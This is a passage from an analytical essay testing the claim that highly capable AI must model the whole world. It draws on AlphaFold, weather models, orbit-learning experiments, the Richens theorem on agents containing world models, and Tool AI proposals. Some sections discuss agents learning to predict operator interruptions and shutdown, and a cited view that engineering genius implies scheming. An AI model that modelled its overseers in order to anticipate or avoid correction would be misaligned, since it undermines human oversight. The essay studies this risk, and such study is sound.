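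Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that very few fields offer good conditions for training. Reed thinks an AI that automated AI research would not quickly become superhuman at everything else, because systems get good at what they can practice. Programming is unusual in that the written record is the work itself. For most other jobs, the available text describes the work without recording how anyone did it, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Simulations can't provide the missing practice where success depends on what customers will want, because nobody knows that until the customers choose.

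Reed admits that some of the essay's claims are bombastic and offers little evidence on how many fields lack usable data. But if the argument is even roughly right, protein folding and weather are unusually favorable cases, and narrow systems would do worse in most other fields. General systems would too, because they also need practice.

### Subtasks and domains

Every system in the table has mastered a subtask instead of a domain, and a defender of the whole-world claim can point to this. But the same is true of most experts, such as hurricane specialists, who do not order evacuations.

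If a defender of the claim keeps widening the domain, the claim eventually becomes true by definition. Suppose a system predicts drug toxicity better than any laboratory, and the defender answers that real medicine includes persuading patients to take their pills. A system that persuades patients does need a model of patients, but only because the defender has added them to the task. The claim is then no longer a prediction about what a capable system will learn on its own.

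Both sides could avoid this by agreeing on what counts as a domain before they see any results. For example, a task might count if people did it professionally before the AI system existed, and if real-world measurements already showed how well they did it. Predicting protein structures meets this test, because specialists had been competing to match experimental results since 1994. So does forecasting hurricane tracks, which the National Hurricane Center scores after every season. GNoME fails the test because most of its results were checked only by another calculation, and BrainBench fails because picking out altered abstracts is not a task people do professionally.

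By this criterion, AlphaFold 2 and the cyclone model refute the expert-level version of the claim, that a system needs wider knowledge to beat experts. A defender could just as fairly define the domain more broadly, as protecting people from storms, and no system in the table has mastered a domain in that sense. The narrower criterion suits the question of whether great skill brings wide knowledge with it, while the broader one suits the question of whether AI could take over an organization's work without such knowledge.

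The literature on rich domains already distinguishes difficulty from richness. *Rich domain* ranks abstract Go, one of the hardest board games, as less rich than real-world tic-tac-toe. Predicting a protein's shape is likewise extremely hard but not rich.

### Knowledge that people supplied

Another objection is that, although the trained networks are narrow, people did the world modeling for them. Scientists chose problems that a network could solve, gathered the data and designed the network to suit the data. The Protein Data Bank alone took over fifty years and tens of billions of dollars to build. Even so, AlphaFold 2 had very little training data for its size. By one estimate, it had about 0.4 units per parameter, while a common rule for language models is 20. Its designers made up for this partly by building in what they knew about protein geometry.

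All this is true, but the whole-world claim is about what the system itself must contain. An AI can't plan around its operators using knowledge that only its designers have. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe could measure the planets for two decades because the king paid for an observatory. Johannes Kepler later used those measurements to work out that planets move in ellipses, but the equation for an ellipse contains no information about Denmark.

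In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) expect that as computing power grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model. They think such a model will still do best if it concentrates on proteins. AlphaFold 3 fits this pattern because it moves individual atoms, whereas AlphaFold 2 moved rigid pieces that its designers had built in.

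The objection does matter for how these systems are developed further. WeatherNext 3's developers, for example, had to correct biases caused by an uneven network of weather stations. The predictor cannot do this itself because it has no information about where its data come from. A company that wants faster progress could give the job to a general AI agent. The predictor would remain narrow, but the company would then depend on a second system that models weather stations, data sets and probably the people who maintain them.

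### Improvement without end

No list of successes can disprove MIRI's claim that an AI can't get "arbitrarily better" at medicine without reasoning about the larger world. But for some targets, predictions can only improve up to a limit. Chaos probably makes the weather on a particular day unpredictable more than two or three weeks ahead, however much a forecaster knows about the rest of the world.

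Measurement error sets another kind of ceiling. Suppose that analysts can locate the center of a hurricane only to within r kilometers, and that a model's real error is m. If the two errors are independent, the typical error that the analysts record is

√(m² + r²).

With r = 15, when a model's real error falls from 40 kilometers to 10, its recorded error falls from 43 to 18. A model with a real error of 2 kilometers would have a recorded error of 15.1, and a perfect model would have 15. Fully distinguishing those two models would take a huge number of storms.

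Small gains in accuracy can be just as hard to detect. In the invented rain forecast used earlier to illustrate input sufficiency, knowing everything about the rest of the world raised accuracy from 90% to 91%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a gain at the usual 5% significance level, a forecaster needs about

9.6 / gain

daily forecasts. A gain of one percentage point takes 960 days, or 2.6 years. A gain of a hundredth of a point, from knowledge that changes the forecast a hundred times less often, would take about 260 years. Data from many towns would shorten the wait. Training has the same problem, however, because it can reward only the differences that show up in its examples.

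For targets like these, making predictions "arbitrarily better" would soon mean improving them in ways nobody could observe. But today's systems have not reached their limits. Pangu-Weather's forecasts, for example, stay skillful for about nine days, well short of the estimated limit. The argument is also a weak answer to MIRI on medicine, where treatments could improve enormously before approaching any known limit, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about how patients live.

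MIRI adds that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could work out computer programming and machine learning for itself, as humanity did. But unlike a system that only predicts, humanity had goals that computers helped it achieve and centuries to try things out.

### Prediction and steering

MIRI imagines that a medical AI would need "reasonably general prediction and steering capabilities" to do its job well. The systems in the table only predict. A defender of the whole-world claim can therefore say that these systems are the wrong kind of evidence, because the claim matters most for systems that steer.

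The best formal support for this view is the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where every state can eventually lead to every other. In each state, the agent can see everything and chooses among at least two actions, each of which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

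An observer can then work out the probabilities by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose that pressing a button produces a red light with probability p and a green light otherwise. The agent must go left or right and then press the button 100 times. If it goes left, it wins when at most k of the lights are red, and if it goes right, it wins when more than k are. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent goes right when k is 20 and left when k is 40. It switches when k is close to 30, so the observer can infer that p is about 0.3.

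If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.3 and n = 101, this comes to 0.065 for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and 0.092 for an agent that succeeds half as often. An agent that pursues longer goals or succeeds more often must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from them.

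The proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* applies to agents that act with some randomness only if they succeed more than half as often as a perfect agent.

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern the very next step. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is more likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices. This exemption does not cover predictors as such. AlphaFold falls outside the theorem because it pursues no goals. GraphCast is close to a world model in the theorem's sense, an estimate of how likely each next state is after each action. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere, but its predictions don't depend on actions, and it gives a single forecast instead of probabilities.

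The formula also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose operators interrupt an agent in one of every 1,000 steps. For p = 0.001, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.0045, so the theorem allows a model in which interruptions never happen. The bound falls to 0.001 only when goals run to about 2,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover a permanent shutdown, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

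An agent that did learn about interruptions might learn only how often they follow certain actions, not that people cause them. It would be hard to stay ignorant of this in a long project, because whether operators step in depends on what they have noticed and what they want. The agent would need something like a model of the operators to predict interruptions well.

The theorem therefore makes the whole-world claim more plausible for agents with long-term goals in a world that includes people. AlphaFold can't refute that version of the claim. But anyone who defends only that version has given up the original claim, which covered any system that keeps improving at a real-world domain. Giving it up may matter little in practice if, as Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, people are trying to build AIs that steer.

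### Accurate orbits without gravity

Richens and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 and GNoME as systems that solve prediction tasks in fields that people cannot yet model. Nobody knows exactly what to look for in these fields, so it is hard to check whether such a system has found the underlying laws. Planetary motion is an easier test because Newton's law of gravity is simple and well known. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

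Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. To test whether it had learned gravity, the researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

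They then gave the network similar training on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described the forces it predicted. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. One depended only on the mass of one body, not on distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same program recovered the correct law from every sample.

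Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to find legal moves.

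The network failed on orbits partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on simpler orbits, using plain numbers as coordinates and adding noise to make the networks robust to their own errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given.

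Newton's laws need only two past positions. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Networks that saw two positions represented the gravitational force almost exactly. Networks that saw 100 positions represented the force only roughly, but they represented the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost exactly. They had found Kepler's description of the orbit instead of Newton's explanation.

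The networks that used ellipses also predicted the orbits better, partly because of how errors in the data affect each method. If each position is off by a typical amount e, the first two terms of Newton's formula together are off by √(2² + 1²) × e, or about 2.2e, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. Liu and colleagues still suspect that a network needs the underlying law to handle situations very different from its training data, but they did not test this.

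Three bodies that attract one another are a harder case, because their paths are often chaotic and follow no simple curve. In a 2026 experiment, five networks with about 37,000 parameters each learned three-body motion from 20 million simulated examples. The best one calculated how the two bodies in each pair affect each other, much as gravity works. A transformer, the general design behind language models, beat it on 30-second forecasts only when it had a million parameters and three times as much training data.

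Both networks still made predictions that broke the laws of physics. For the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, all moving in one plane, the transformer predicted that the bodies would leave the plane, though no force acted in that direction. The pairwise network kept them roughly in the plane but predicted that the Earth would move toward the Sun.

Human astronomers have also made good predictions without knowing a cause. In the 1770s, Johann Bode popularized a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance:

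distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ.

For the first planet beyond Saturn, n is 6 and the rule gives 19.6. Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2. For the next planet the rule gives 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1.

High accuracy on familiar cases is poor evidence that a system has learned even the narrow physics of its task, let alone anything about the wider world. Failures on unfamiliar cases suggest that a system would need to learn the physics better to keep improving. That fits the limit version of the whole-world claim, but the physics in question, including gravity, is still part of the task.

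A fuller model seems most useful to a system that has to perform many tasks. In the Othello tests, networks that made better use of the true state of the board learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more pieces. AlphaFold 2 never has to learn a new task, so it has less to gain from a fuller model.

### Building on narrow systems

Some writers want society to rely on narrow systems instead of building general ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would halt the development of AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He would instead build "Tool AI," which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. He proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine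 all three.

AlphaFold is a good example of such a tool, since it is very capable but has almost no autonomy or generality. Aguirre also expects that people could combine many tools, under human oversight, into larger systems that would transform medicine and science. The cases give less support to this expectation, because someone has to choose the tools, check their output and decide what to do next. If an AI agent does that, the combined system could have the autonomy and generality that Aguirre wants to keep out.

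Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, favor specialists mainly because they expect them to perform better. They want the field to aim for AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any useful task. In their view, a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at proteins, because tasks compete for the network's limited capacity. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is weak support for specialists, because most possible problems have no pattern, while real problems have a lot in common. For example, general language models did better than specialized ones at predicting which genes would matter in an experiment.

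They recommend giving AI general knowledge and a world model, so that it can plan and pick up new skills quickly. Such a specialist might excel at a single task and still have a world model that includes the fact that it has operators. Its success would not be evidence against the whole-world claim, and it wouldn't necessarily be safe just because its job is narrow.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks, and argues that narrow systems, which lack it, can never do anything truly transformative. On this view, any system with a genius for engineering also has a genius for scheming.

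AlphaFold and the cyclone model don't settle whether the claim is true, because they have improved research and forecasting but have not transformed medicine or disaster planning. A narrow AI that found cures for cancer, which MIRI thinks might be possible, would be a clear counterexample.

Intelligence, whether narrow or general, may not be the main thing missing. Transformer points to a lack of data on cancer and a need for instruments and institutions, and argues that no number of AI geniuses in data centers could make up for these as quickly as AI companies expect. If so, better data might help both narrow and general AI more than a better network would.
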